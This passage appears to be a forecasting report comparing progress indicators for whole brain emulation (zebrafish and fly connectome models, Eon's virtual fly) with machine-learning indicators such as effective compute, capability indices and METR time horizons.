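The Zebrafish Activity Prediction Benchmark (*ZAPBench*) is the first forecasting test to cover most of a vertebrate's brain. To create it, Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) filmed a larval zebrafish's brain for about two hours while showing the fish nine kinds of visual scene, including drifting patterns, flashes and darkness. Janelia, Harvard and Google are reconstructing the same fish's wiring. Software picked out 71,721 neurons in the film, about half of the roughly 140,000 in the newer reconstruction, and produced 7,879 brightness values for each, one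 every 0.9 seconds.

A model receives either the last 4 or the last 256 values and has to predict the next 32, or about half a minute of activity. Its score is the mean absolute error:

error = average of |predicted activity − recorded activity|

The average covers all the neurons and every possible starting time in the test data, and a lower score is better. In eight of the conditions, modellers train on 70% of the recording, use 10% to choose between models and test on the remaining 20%. They can use the ninth condition only for testing.

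Lueckmann and colleagues compared several models with two simple methods. One predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average. The other predicts the neuron's average response to earlier showings of the same stimulus. Most models usually beat both. But when models received only four values and had to predict 32 steps ahead, fewer than half of the runs (53 of 120) beat the stimulus average. A neural network that worked directly on the three-dimensional video did best with short inputs, while most models performed about equally well with long ones.

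One of the models that did well with long inputs predicted each neuron's activity only from that neuron's past activity. Models that could also use the activity of other neurons had no clear advantage. This is a bad sign for the benchmark as a measure of progress towards emulation, because an emulation has to capture how neurons affect one another.

AI systems have since improved the scores. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) had a language model repeatedly rewrite forecasting programs, building on the versions that scored best. One resulting program beat all the original models, including the video network, at every forecast distance except one step ahead, where another AI-written program did best. A version based on the biophysics of neurons only matched the ordinary time-series models, so the best of these forecasters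 are simulations rather than emulations.

Nobody knows what score a perfect model would get. It would still make some errors, because synapses release neurotransmitter partly at random and the fish may have smelled or felt things that the experimenters did not control. Forecasters therefore can't use a score to calculate how close a model is to an emulation.

*BrainWideBench* (2026) includes a similar forecasting task for recordings from several brain regions at once. It also notes that recordings can drift over long periods, making it uncertain which neuron a signal comes from.

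### Accurate predictions from the wrong model

Even a nearly perfect score can be misleading. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) demonstrated this with a simulated zebrafish whose circuitry they knew exactly. They recorded 36 units of the circuit that turns visual motion into swimming. They then used AI to search for programs that predicted the recordings, using three patterns of motion for training and holding back a fourth for the final test.

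The best program's error on familiar patterns was almost ten times lower than that of standard forecasting methods, but it did much worse on the new pattern. It also did not work like the real circuit, because it relied on connections between neurons in a layer where the real circuit has none, and made little use of the inputs that drive that layer.

The researchers then repeated the search using information about which connections existed, but not how strong they were. The best program from this search performed far better on the new pattern. It also recovered which connections were excitatory or inhibitory and their rough relative strengths. Its error in reproducing the circuit's connections was less than one-thirtieth of the first program's.

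This supports the plan to combine recordings with connectomes, since a plain wiring diagram was enough to guide the search towards the right mechanism. But the test was easy, because the circuit had only 36 units and the researchers could observe all of them, and the visual input, at high quality. In the real fish, the recording covers only about half the neurons and measures their activity through a slow calcium signal.

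Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski also ran the true circuit without its visual input. The circuit went quiet, so it predicted activity less accurately than assuming that each neuron would stay at its recent average. A benchmark that leaves out sensory input could therefore rank a perfect model below a trivial one. ZAPBench does let models use information about the visual stimulus, but not about other senses. The researchers recommend judging models mainly on new kinds of stimulus or on experiments that disturb the circuit.

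### Switching neurons on and off

The 2024 fruit fly model by Philip Shiu and colleagues has done best on this kind of test. It is also remarkably simple. As Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, all its neurons have the same resting voltage, firing threshold and time constant. The strength of each connection comes from the wiring diagram:

strength = W × number of synapses × (+1 if excitatory, −1 if inhibitory)

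Shiu's team found W, a single constant for the whole brain, by trial and error. The signs come from the neurotransmitter that software infers for each neuron. If one neuron makes 20 excitatory synapses onto a second neuron and 5 onto a third, its effect on the second is four times as strong as its effect on the third.

When the modellers switched on simulated neurons that sense sugar or water, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to those tastes and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. The model also predicted which neurons could activate the motor neurons for feeding, and experiments that used light to activate neurons in real flies supported these predictions. Switching on simulated touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae activated the known circuit for grooming the antennae.

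These results are good evidence that a connectome contains a lot of information about function, at least in flies. But feeding and grooming are well-studied reflexes, and predicting which neurons become active is easier than predicting exactly when they fire. Mineault also points out that flies' brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring determines much of what flies do, whereas learning shapes much more of the function of a mammal's cortex. The same method could therefore work much less well in a mouse.

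Lappalainen and colleagues built a second fly model, which covers 64 cell types in the visual system. They fixed the network's wiring to match the connectome and trained the remaining parameters on a visual task. The model then predicted neural activity across the fly's motion-detecting system. Like the results from the simulated fish, this suggests that wiring can narrow down the possible models enough for training to find a realistic one.

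### The worm objection

The worm seems to be a strong counterexample to any forecast based on connectomes. Biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986, yet nobody has convincingly emulated its roughly 300 neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best worm models connect simulated neurons to a body in a simulated environment, and reproduce specific basic behaviours. A sceptic can reasonably ask why a mouse or human connectome should lead to an emulation when the worm's hasn't in 40 years.

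The usual reply is that modellers lacked recordings, because a moving worm is unusually hard to record, and that the worm's wiring diagram leaves out the chemical signals that pass outside synapses. A zebrafish larva held still under a microscope is much easier to record.

This reply explains the slow progress fairly well, but if it is right, wiring alone isn't enough to model the worm. Researchers can also test it. Zanichelli and colleagues mention proposals to use optogenetics to measure how neurons throughout the worm respond to their inputs. If the models improve greatly with these measurements, missing data was holding them back. If they still fail, forecasters should expect emulations of every larger animal to come later than they had predicted.

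### Eon's "uploaded" fly

Giving a brain model a body makes it easier to watch, but it also makes the model harder to evaluate. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself and then ate. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Eon's chief executive called the fly "a real uploaded animal" (Andregg, 2026).

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop with four parts:

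1. Events in the virtual world, such as contact with food or dust, activate the corresponding sensory neurons.
2. The Shiu model calculates how the brain responds over the next 15 milliseconds.
3. Software reads the activity of a few output neurons and turns it into simple commands for the body.
4. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

Most of the difficulty is in the third part. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. Eon used only a few of them. One type controlled forward speed, two controlled turning and another triggered grooming, while a motor neuron for the mouthparts triggered feeding. Eon's staff set by hand how strongly these neurons affected the body.

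The commands then went to controllers in NeuroMechFly, an existing virtual fly body with 87 joints. Its walking controller had already learned to imitate the gait of real flies. The brain model could signal "walk" or "turn left", but the controller generated the movements of the six legs. NeuroMechFly's developers had already shown similar behaviour without a connectome.

Eon's technical post was much more cautious than Andregg's announcement. In it, Eon called the visual activity shown in the video "decorative" because it had little influence on what the fly did. Eon also acknowledged that hunger, hormones, learning and most other internal states were missing, and that the result did not prove that wiring alone can reproduce a fly's behaviour. Andregg had already said that the model had no plasticity and couldn't form long-term memories, and that Eon couldn't trace the motor neurons because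 the scan behind the connectome didn't include the fly's body.

Andregg also claimed "91% behavior accuracy" but did not explain which behaviours Eon had measured or how. Gizmodo reported a company figure of 95% for how well the firing of the virtual neurons matched that of real ones. A forecaster can't make use of either number without knowing what the test was and how a much simpler model would score on it.

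Neuroscientists interviewed for The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) criticised the lack of detailed methods. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, wanted comparisons with real flies on clearly defined measures, and noted that "the fly does not fly". Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon said the model lacked crucial details such as connection strengths. Andregg stood by the claim but said that uploading has "different levels" and that the model wasn't a perfect replica.

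Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) explains why the video was weak evidence. A body with built-in routines for walking and grooming can turn almost any signal, including random noise or the output of another animal's brain, into something that looks like behaviour. The virtual world was also so simple that there may have been only one sensible action at each moment. A short script that told the fly to groom when dusty, eat when it touched food and otherwise walk forward could have produced much the same video.

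According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and got the fly to walk, even though worms have no legs. They did this by using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions, to train a separate network that translated the model's motor signals into leg movements.

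The "digital sphinx" differs from Eon's system in using a trained translator, whereas Eon's post describes links set by hand. But it still shows that a walking fly is not evidence of a working fly brain. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggested checking, as a control, whether a randomly connected brain can produce the same behaviour. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia said that Eon hadn't published enough for anyone to know whether its model was more accurate than a random network. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, agreed that Eon's model was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and said he might prefer to call it an embodied model.

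Eon took the existing 2024 brain model and connected it to a body. This is useful engineering and could make later tests easier, but the announcement was not evidence that anyone understood the fly's brain better than before, so it should have had little effect on forecasts for larger animals. The Verge reports that Eon wants to emulate a mouse brain within two years, although nobody has yet mapped more than a small fraction of one.

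### The fly that played video games

In September 2026 it happened again on a larger scale. Janelia and Google released the finished male fly connectome on 3 September, and the next day Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, posted a video of it controlling a fly in Minecraft. *A Digital Fly Brain Has Taken Over the Internet* (Ferreira, 2026) describes how other programmers soon used the connectome to play Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber, trade bitcoin and park a car. *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (Gil, 2026) adds Super Mario 64 to the list.

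Mineault looked for the source code behind these demonstrations and concluded that most of those he could check did not show a complete path from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber fly said it was overtrained on one song and couldn't play others. It made little use of what it saw, so it had mostly memorised a sequence of moves.

In two other approaches, Mineault writes, "the connectome is beside the point". Some programmers added a flexible trainable program that read the connectome's activity and chose the actions. Such a program can learn to play using almost any sufficiently varied set of signals, as the digital sphinx did. Others adjusted the connectome itself by backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial neural networks, which changes connection strengths to reduce errors. This keeps the fly's wiring pattern, but the connection strengths come from training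 on the game instead of from the fly.

A simple test of any of these demonstrations would be to shuffle the connections, keep everything else the same, and train the system again. If the shuffled brain plays just as well, the fly's particular wiring did not matter. The programmers could also freeze the trained parts and try a new game or song.

Smith built a first version within a day of the release, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so a hobbyist can now easily run a fly-sized network. The connectome was a more important advance than the games. Unlike the map that Eon used, it includes the nerve cord, so modellers can now follow signals from the brain to the motor neurons. Mineault calls this a potential game changer for controlling virtual bodies, but still considers a full loop through an intact connectome a research problem.

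### Testing whether a model learns

Researchers can't test the Shiu model or Eon's fly for learning, because the synapses in both never change. They have little data for adding realistic plasticity, but they already have some recordings that could test it. In one ZAPBench condition, the experimenters changed how far the virtual scene moved each time the fish swam, and the fish adjusted how hard it swam. A good model should make the same adjustment at about the same speed, without having been fitted to that part of the recording.

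Testing longer-lasting learning would need a different experiment. Researchers could train some flies to avoid an odour, leave others untrained, and map all their brains. If the models preserved what the flies had learned, only the models of trained flies should avoid the odour. This would also test whether a scan captures an individual's memories, one of the Carboncopies Foundation's proposed criteria. A generic fly model, however realistic, would fail because it would give the same response for every fly.

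In September the AI researchers Nico Christie and Peter Wang said in a social media post that they had run the male fly connectome and found groups of neurons that could let the fly navigate by means of rapid changes in its synapses. Confirming this hypothesis would require tests in real flies.

### Scoring brain models

Zanichelli and colleagues also rate models by what they include. They say they score each model from 0 to 3 on each of ten dimensions, although their published tables have eleven columns. Four dimensions concern what the model does: how complex its behaviour is, whether it has an individual's personality, how well it copes with unfamiliar situations, and how long it can go on learning. Scores for learning range from 0 for a model that can't learn to 3 for one that keeps learning over years.

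The other seven columns concern how the model represents the brain. The table below summarises the ends of each scale. Its last column gives scores for the Shiu model based on the published descriptions, so they may differ from those Zanichelli and colleagues gave it.

| Dimension | 0 points | 3 points | Shiu model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Artificial connections | Accurate, complete connectome | 3 |
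| Neurons included | Small circuit | Roughly the whole body | 2 |
| Cell types | Only one | Diverse, possibly including non-neuronal cells | 1 |
| Plasticity | None | Full, with connections growing and disappearing | 0 |
| Neuron detail | No description given | Several compartments | 2 |
| Neuromodulation | None | Interacting systems with feedback | 0 |
| Time resolution | None or very coarse | Microseconds or faster | 2 |

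The Shiu model gets only one point for cell types because it distinguishes excitatory from inhibitory neurons but otherwise treats all neurons alike. For the same reason, it probably isn't a minimal brain emulation, which must represent the diversity of cell types.

Adding up the points would be a mistake. Fudan's 86-billion-neuron simulation would probably score only one or two points less than the fly model, because its wiring is statistical, even though the fly model's predictions have done well in experiments and the human model has no comparable record. The scale also gives points for most ingredients if they are merely present, so a modeller could gain points by adding plasticity rules that are completely wrong.

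The individual columns are more useful because they show what nobody has managed yet. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no model scores highly on every dimension and that some features are missing from every model. A forecaster can watch for the first model to combine a real connectome with plasticity and neuromodulation, then check whether it passes the tests of activity and behaviour.

### Results that would be a real advance

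For the zebrafish, an important result would be a model that uses the ZAPBench fish's own wiring to beat the best forecasting programs on the condition kept for testing, and that loses this advantage when its makers shuffle the wiring. This may not come until 2028 because of the limits on publishing from the unfinished connectome. The ZAPBench fish is dead, so researchers would have to use other fish to check the model's predictions of what happens when neurons are switched on or off.

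Flies are better suited to that check because their brains are so similar to one another that predictions from one connectome can be tested in many other flies. The most convincing result would be a model of the male fly's brain and nerve cord that moves a virtual body through its own motor neurons, with no ready-made walking routine. Its makers would publish predictions of the effects of silencing particular neurons, including neurons unrelated to feeding or grooming, before another laboratory runs the experiments.

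A model that works like the brain it copies should also reproduce activity that has no immediate effect on movement. Flies have a ring of neurons that acts as an internal compass, and a patch of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. If the same patch appeared in the model and tracked the fly's heading without being trained to, that would be much better evidence of emulation than the model playing Doom.

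## Which indicators track progress in machine learning?

Developers of AI built from scratch have many more measurements than builders of brain models, because anyone can test a finished AI model. Input indicators measure what goes into a model, such as computing power, money and better methods, while output indicators measure what the finished model can do. Inputs change earlier, since a company has to buy chips before it can train models on them, but outputs are closer to what forecasters want to predict.

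### Compute, spending and efficiency

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Companies rarely publish it, so outsiders estimate it from the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed achieved in training and how long training took. Spending is easier to find because listed companies report it, but much of the money pays for chips that run experiments or serve users. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how they divide their computing power, which would make spending easier to interpret.

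Neither indicator captures better methods, which let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Forecasters combine hardware and methods in one quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency gain

Suppose a company trained a model with 10^25 operations two years ago and now trains one with 10^26. If methods became six times as efficient each year, they are now 6 × 6 = 36 times as efficient. Matching the new model with the old methods would have taken 10^26 × 36 = 3.6 × 10^27 operations, which is the new model's effective compute. Effective compute has therefore grown 360-fold, of which physical compute accounts for a factor of ten.

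The sixfold rate is the central estimate of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They gave each model a capability score C, based on its benchmark results, and assumed that

C = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. Models of the same generation share their methods, so k can be estimated by comparing models of different sizes within a generation. Estimates of k from three generations of Meta's Llama averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, the estimated b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same improvement from compute alone would have required e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, times as much compute each year.

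This estimate of k rests on only twelve models. The estimated yearly gain is four- or fivefold for two of the Llama generations and twentyfold for the third. The full range of uncertainty runs from 1 (no gain) to 50, so effective compute in the example could have grown between tenfold and 25,000-fold.

Estimates of physical compute can also be wrong. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates for the company's models had typically been too high. Kaplan put most of the Claude models released in 2026 below 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, this total includes the later stages of training. A commenter on that post noted that the strongest models could still have used more, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most"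 of them.

Errors like this lead forecasters to attribute too much progress to hardware. If an estimate of a model's compute is three times too high, the formula makes the model's methods look a third as efficient as they are. Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities, though he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

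Companies can also track pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. For each token (a word or part of a word), the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. Developers average this over a large body of text and often report the result as perplexity, which is e^loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

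OpenAI published its loss trend in November 2026, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, but it doesn't capture anything a model learns from reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches it to solve science problems and write code. It can also diverge from other measures. OpenAI's perplexity recently improved faster than its earlier trend, while two capability indices stayed on trend. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, hypothesize that this gap may arise because models differ in how well they use several output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

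### Benchmarks and capability indices

A benchmark is a standard set of problems that software can score. It measures progress only while models get some of the problems right and some wrong. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the best models scored under 1%. Eight months later, the foundation verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, using a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, so the result depends heavily on the software around the model.

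Ho and colleagues get around saturation by combining many benchmarks. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and a slope α:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

When a model's capability, C, equals a benchmark's difficulty, D, the model scores 50%. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2. GPT-4, with an estimated capability of 1.60, would score 31%, and GPT-5, at 2.65, would score 79%. A second improvement of the same size would raise the score to 97%, and a third would raise it to 99.6%. Progress on the benchmark would seem to stop even though the models were improving as much as before.

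The team fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Many models had taken several of the same tests, so the team could estimate every C and D on one scale and compare models that had no test in common. Epoch AI, the research organisation where three of the paper's authors work, uses this method for its regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

On the paper's original scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Better methods account for about 0.30 of those units. According to the compute formula, the other 0.25 would require training compute to grow about 4.5-fold a year.

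An index can also show when progress speeds up. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But when they tested their detection method on synthetic data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average.

METR later found another acceleration. It estimates that Anthropic's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders can't fully check this finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Epoch AI has also found accelerations on three measures, but they are concentrated in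 programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easy to apply because computers can check answers automatically.

A single index score can't describe every skill. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that asks models to identify places from images. The score also depends on which benchmarks the index includes, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

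Lewis's more basic objection in *General capability* (2026) is that nobody has shown that one unit on an AI scale always represents the same improvement, whereas one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer. A forecaster can still use an index to rank models, but statements such as "progress has doubled" are less reliable because a different formula for turning scores into capability could give a different answer.

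### How METR measures time horizons

METR measures AI in units that are easier to interpret. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years' experience on average. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed.
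2. An AI model attempts each task six times, with tools for writing and running code, and software scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^s)

where t is the task's length, h is the time horizon and s sets how quickly success falls on longer tasks. If t equals h, the chance is one half. With a horizon of 60 minutes and s = 0.86, the model would succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. These numbers fit the original paper, in which horizons at 80% success were about five times shorter than those at 50%.

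A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though models usually finish several times faster than people. The chance of success differs from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

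### From one hour to 27

The newest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the longest horizon METR had measured was about an hour, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

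The horizon grew from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months, which is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. At METR's rate of one every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 47 hours. The one-hour and 27-hour horizons come from different sets of tasks, so the discrepancy doesn't mean that either figure is wrong.

An earlier change of tasks shows how much this can matter. In January 2026 METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, and also revised or removed some old ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives estimates for the same models before and after:

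| Model | Horizon on old tasks (minutes) | Horizon on new tasks (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR also switched to different testing software, but this had a fairly small effect. Overall, the estimates for older models mostly fell and those for recent models rose, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

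METR needed harder tasks because it had too few that were difficult for the best models. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Its estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's January set had 31 tasks of at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated how long the others would take. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

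The new tasks also make old forecasts hard to score. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she expected more than 100 hours. Her revised guess was for software tasks like those METR already had, so it can't be compared directly with the 27-hour horizon reported in November, which seems to favour her first forecast. A model with a 27-hour horizon on the new, harder tasks might have a much longer horizon on the old ones.

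### How reliable is the trend?

The doubling time is more certain than any one model's time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with different treatments of the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons rose by 28 to 47% when the analysis accounted for people who had tried a task and failed. According to METR (2026), the choice of tasks often creates uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction, and fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%.

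Such errors matter fairly little to a forecaster, because even a twofold error in every horizon moves a predicted date by only 3.6 months. An error in the doubling time matters more. ErnestScribbler's test doesn't cover the effect of changing the tasks, and a change of tasks in January shortened the doubling time by about 20%.

A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete may be harder to achieve from some starting points than from others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes some of the growth before 2025 less impressive, but not the growth since March 2025, because the best models had already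 passed 30 minutes by then.

The index gives some independent support for the recent trend. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score predicted METR's horizons fairly well, by the formula

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

At 0.55 units a year, this implies a doubling about every four months. Extrapolating from GPT-5 in August 2025 gives about 38 hours for November 2026. The measured 27 hours is close, considering that METR had changed the tasks. But both measures lean towards problems with clear answers, so they could overstate progress on other kinds of work.

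Horizons may become less meaningful as they grow. Cotra points out that a one-hour debugging job is hard to divide, but a team can usually split a month-long software project into smaller pieces. If AI agents could do the same, a model with an 80-hour horizon might be able to keep working on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because planning and dividing up a large project can take weeks.

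### Work that is harder to score

The professionals METR timed are like new hires, because they know little about the project when they start. The tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike many real jobs. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other activities, including self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface, but the horizons differed greatly.

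The November update included some tasks that require judgment. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI got a similar result when it tried six models on its own staff's work. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

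*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at METR's rate, performance on real work would trail benchmark performance by 18 months. Naam thinks the lag is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. If so, forecasters can't correct for it by adding a fixed delay.

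High averages can also hide failures on short, easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 136 groups of four similar questions that most people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models gave the right answer 96 to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues calculated that these five would have an 85.8% chance, on average, of answering all four questions in a group correctly four times each.

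Some of this drop occurs because a model has to be right 16 times in a row. The exam also doesn't show that the best models are less reliable than people. The human testers correctly answered 90.8% of the questions they tried, and Kelly and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that at least one model got wrong.

However, the stricter score shows differences that the average does not. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind when it had to be consistent. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning did little to prevent these perception errors. With more reasoning, the consistency score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. A forecaster interested in jobs that depend on sight would learn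 more from the vision score than from the overall average.

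## How do the two sets of indicators compare?

The table compares the indicators for emulation with those for AI, using the trends from earlier sections.

| Criterion | Whole brain emulation | AI built from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| What forecasters measure | Mostly prerequisites | Some inputs, but mostly what finished models can do |
| How often new data arrive | Every few years for record connectomes | Every few weeks or months, with each major model |
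| Growth rate | Doubling roughly every 2 to 5 years | Time horizon doubling every 3.6 months |
| Distance to a human-level threshold | 19 doublings for neurons mapped, 23 for activity recorded | Perhaps 2 to 6 doublings of the time horizon |
| Certainty about the threshold | High for neurons and volume, low for molecular detail and plasticity | Low |
| Ease of gaming | Hard for connectomes, easy for simulation size and virtual bodies | Fairly easy for any single benchmark |

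A trend is hard to check when new data points are rare. Researchers have set only three notable records for connectome size since 1986, and the one that Januszewski and Jain announced in September came two years after the previous one. If connectomics sped up tomorrow, these records might not show it until 2028, whereas a similar change in AI would probably show up within months.

AI indicators are easier to game. Developers can train a model on problems that resemble a benchmark's, or build software around the model to suit one test, so its score can rise without a matching gain in general ability. A connectome is harder to fake because other laboratories can compare the tracing with the images. But emulation has no standard tests of behaviour, so a company can announce a score on its own measure, as Eon did with its virtual fly.

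### Why partial progress looks so different

A partly capable AI model is already useful, and anyone can test it on the work it is meant to do. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, July 2020) described programs that completed programmers' lines of code as "a little bit useful". Forecasters could then watch the same kind of model improve at programming until, by 2026, it could do day-long software tasks.

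Forecasters can't track a partly complete human emulation by its performance, as they can with AI built from scratch. An emulation built from a connectome with nine-tenths of a person's neurons wouldn't be able to do nine-tenths of that person's job. Models of single brain regions can be useful in medicine, but success there doesn't measure human-level behaviour.

KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, explained the difference with an analogy. Suppose an advanced civilisation kept its nanotechnology locked up nearby. People could get steadily better at picking locks for years without gaining any nanotechnology, and then gain all of it at once. Copying a brain is similar, because the abilities come from evolution and the copiers don't have to understand them. A graph of what emulations can do might therefore stay flat until shortly before the first one works, so forecasters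 would have to measure progress towards copying a brain instead.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano partly disagreed. He saw a continuum between copying a brain in detail and learning useful principles from it. Before an emulation could replace a human worker, better understanding might make emulations cheaper to run, reproduce some features of human thought, or help AI designers, and these would be early signs of progress. He still guessed that emulation was particularly likely to bring a big jump, and KatjaGrace replied that she would expect one wherever much of the ability still came from copying.

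### Small animals as a test of the method

Defenders of emulation forecasts can reasonably answer the problem of partial progress by pointing out that a fly emulation would be a complete emulation of a smaller brain, not a fraction of a human one. Researchers could compare its behaviour with a real fly's, and making it would test every step from recording to modelling. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that any difference between the model and the animal helps to show whether the wiring data, the recordings or the modelling choices are at fault. Schons makes his cost estimates for mice and humans conditional on success with a brain of under a million neurons.

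However, emulating a mammalian brain may require something that emulating an insect brain doesn't, such as realistic plasticity. Nobody knows how much glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and neuromodulators matter in either case. Schons also warns that a model might turn out to need hundreds of molecular labels per neuron, rather than a few.

Fitting a fly model to recordings would skip the step that matters most for emulating humans, inferring function from dead tissue. To test that step, researchers would have to set the model's parameters from tissue images alone and use the recordings only to check the result.

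Failure to emulate a small animal would therefore be stronger evidence than success. If a model of a fly or fish fails despite excellent data, forecasters should become much more pessimistic about every larger brain. Success should make them more optimistic, but they would still need a mouse emulation to show that the method works in mammals.

### Thresholds for AI are disputed too

No agreed time horizon or benchmark score marks human-level AI. In 2020 Cotra thought a related quantity in her model could plausibly be anything from one second to several years. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog post from February 2026, argues that AI probably doesn't need a horizon of years, since most human projects are shorter or can be split up. It cites a guess by the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it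 seriously sped up its own development, but adds that the equivalent number on METR's graph might be very different.

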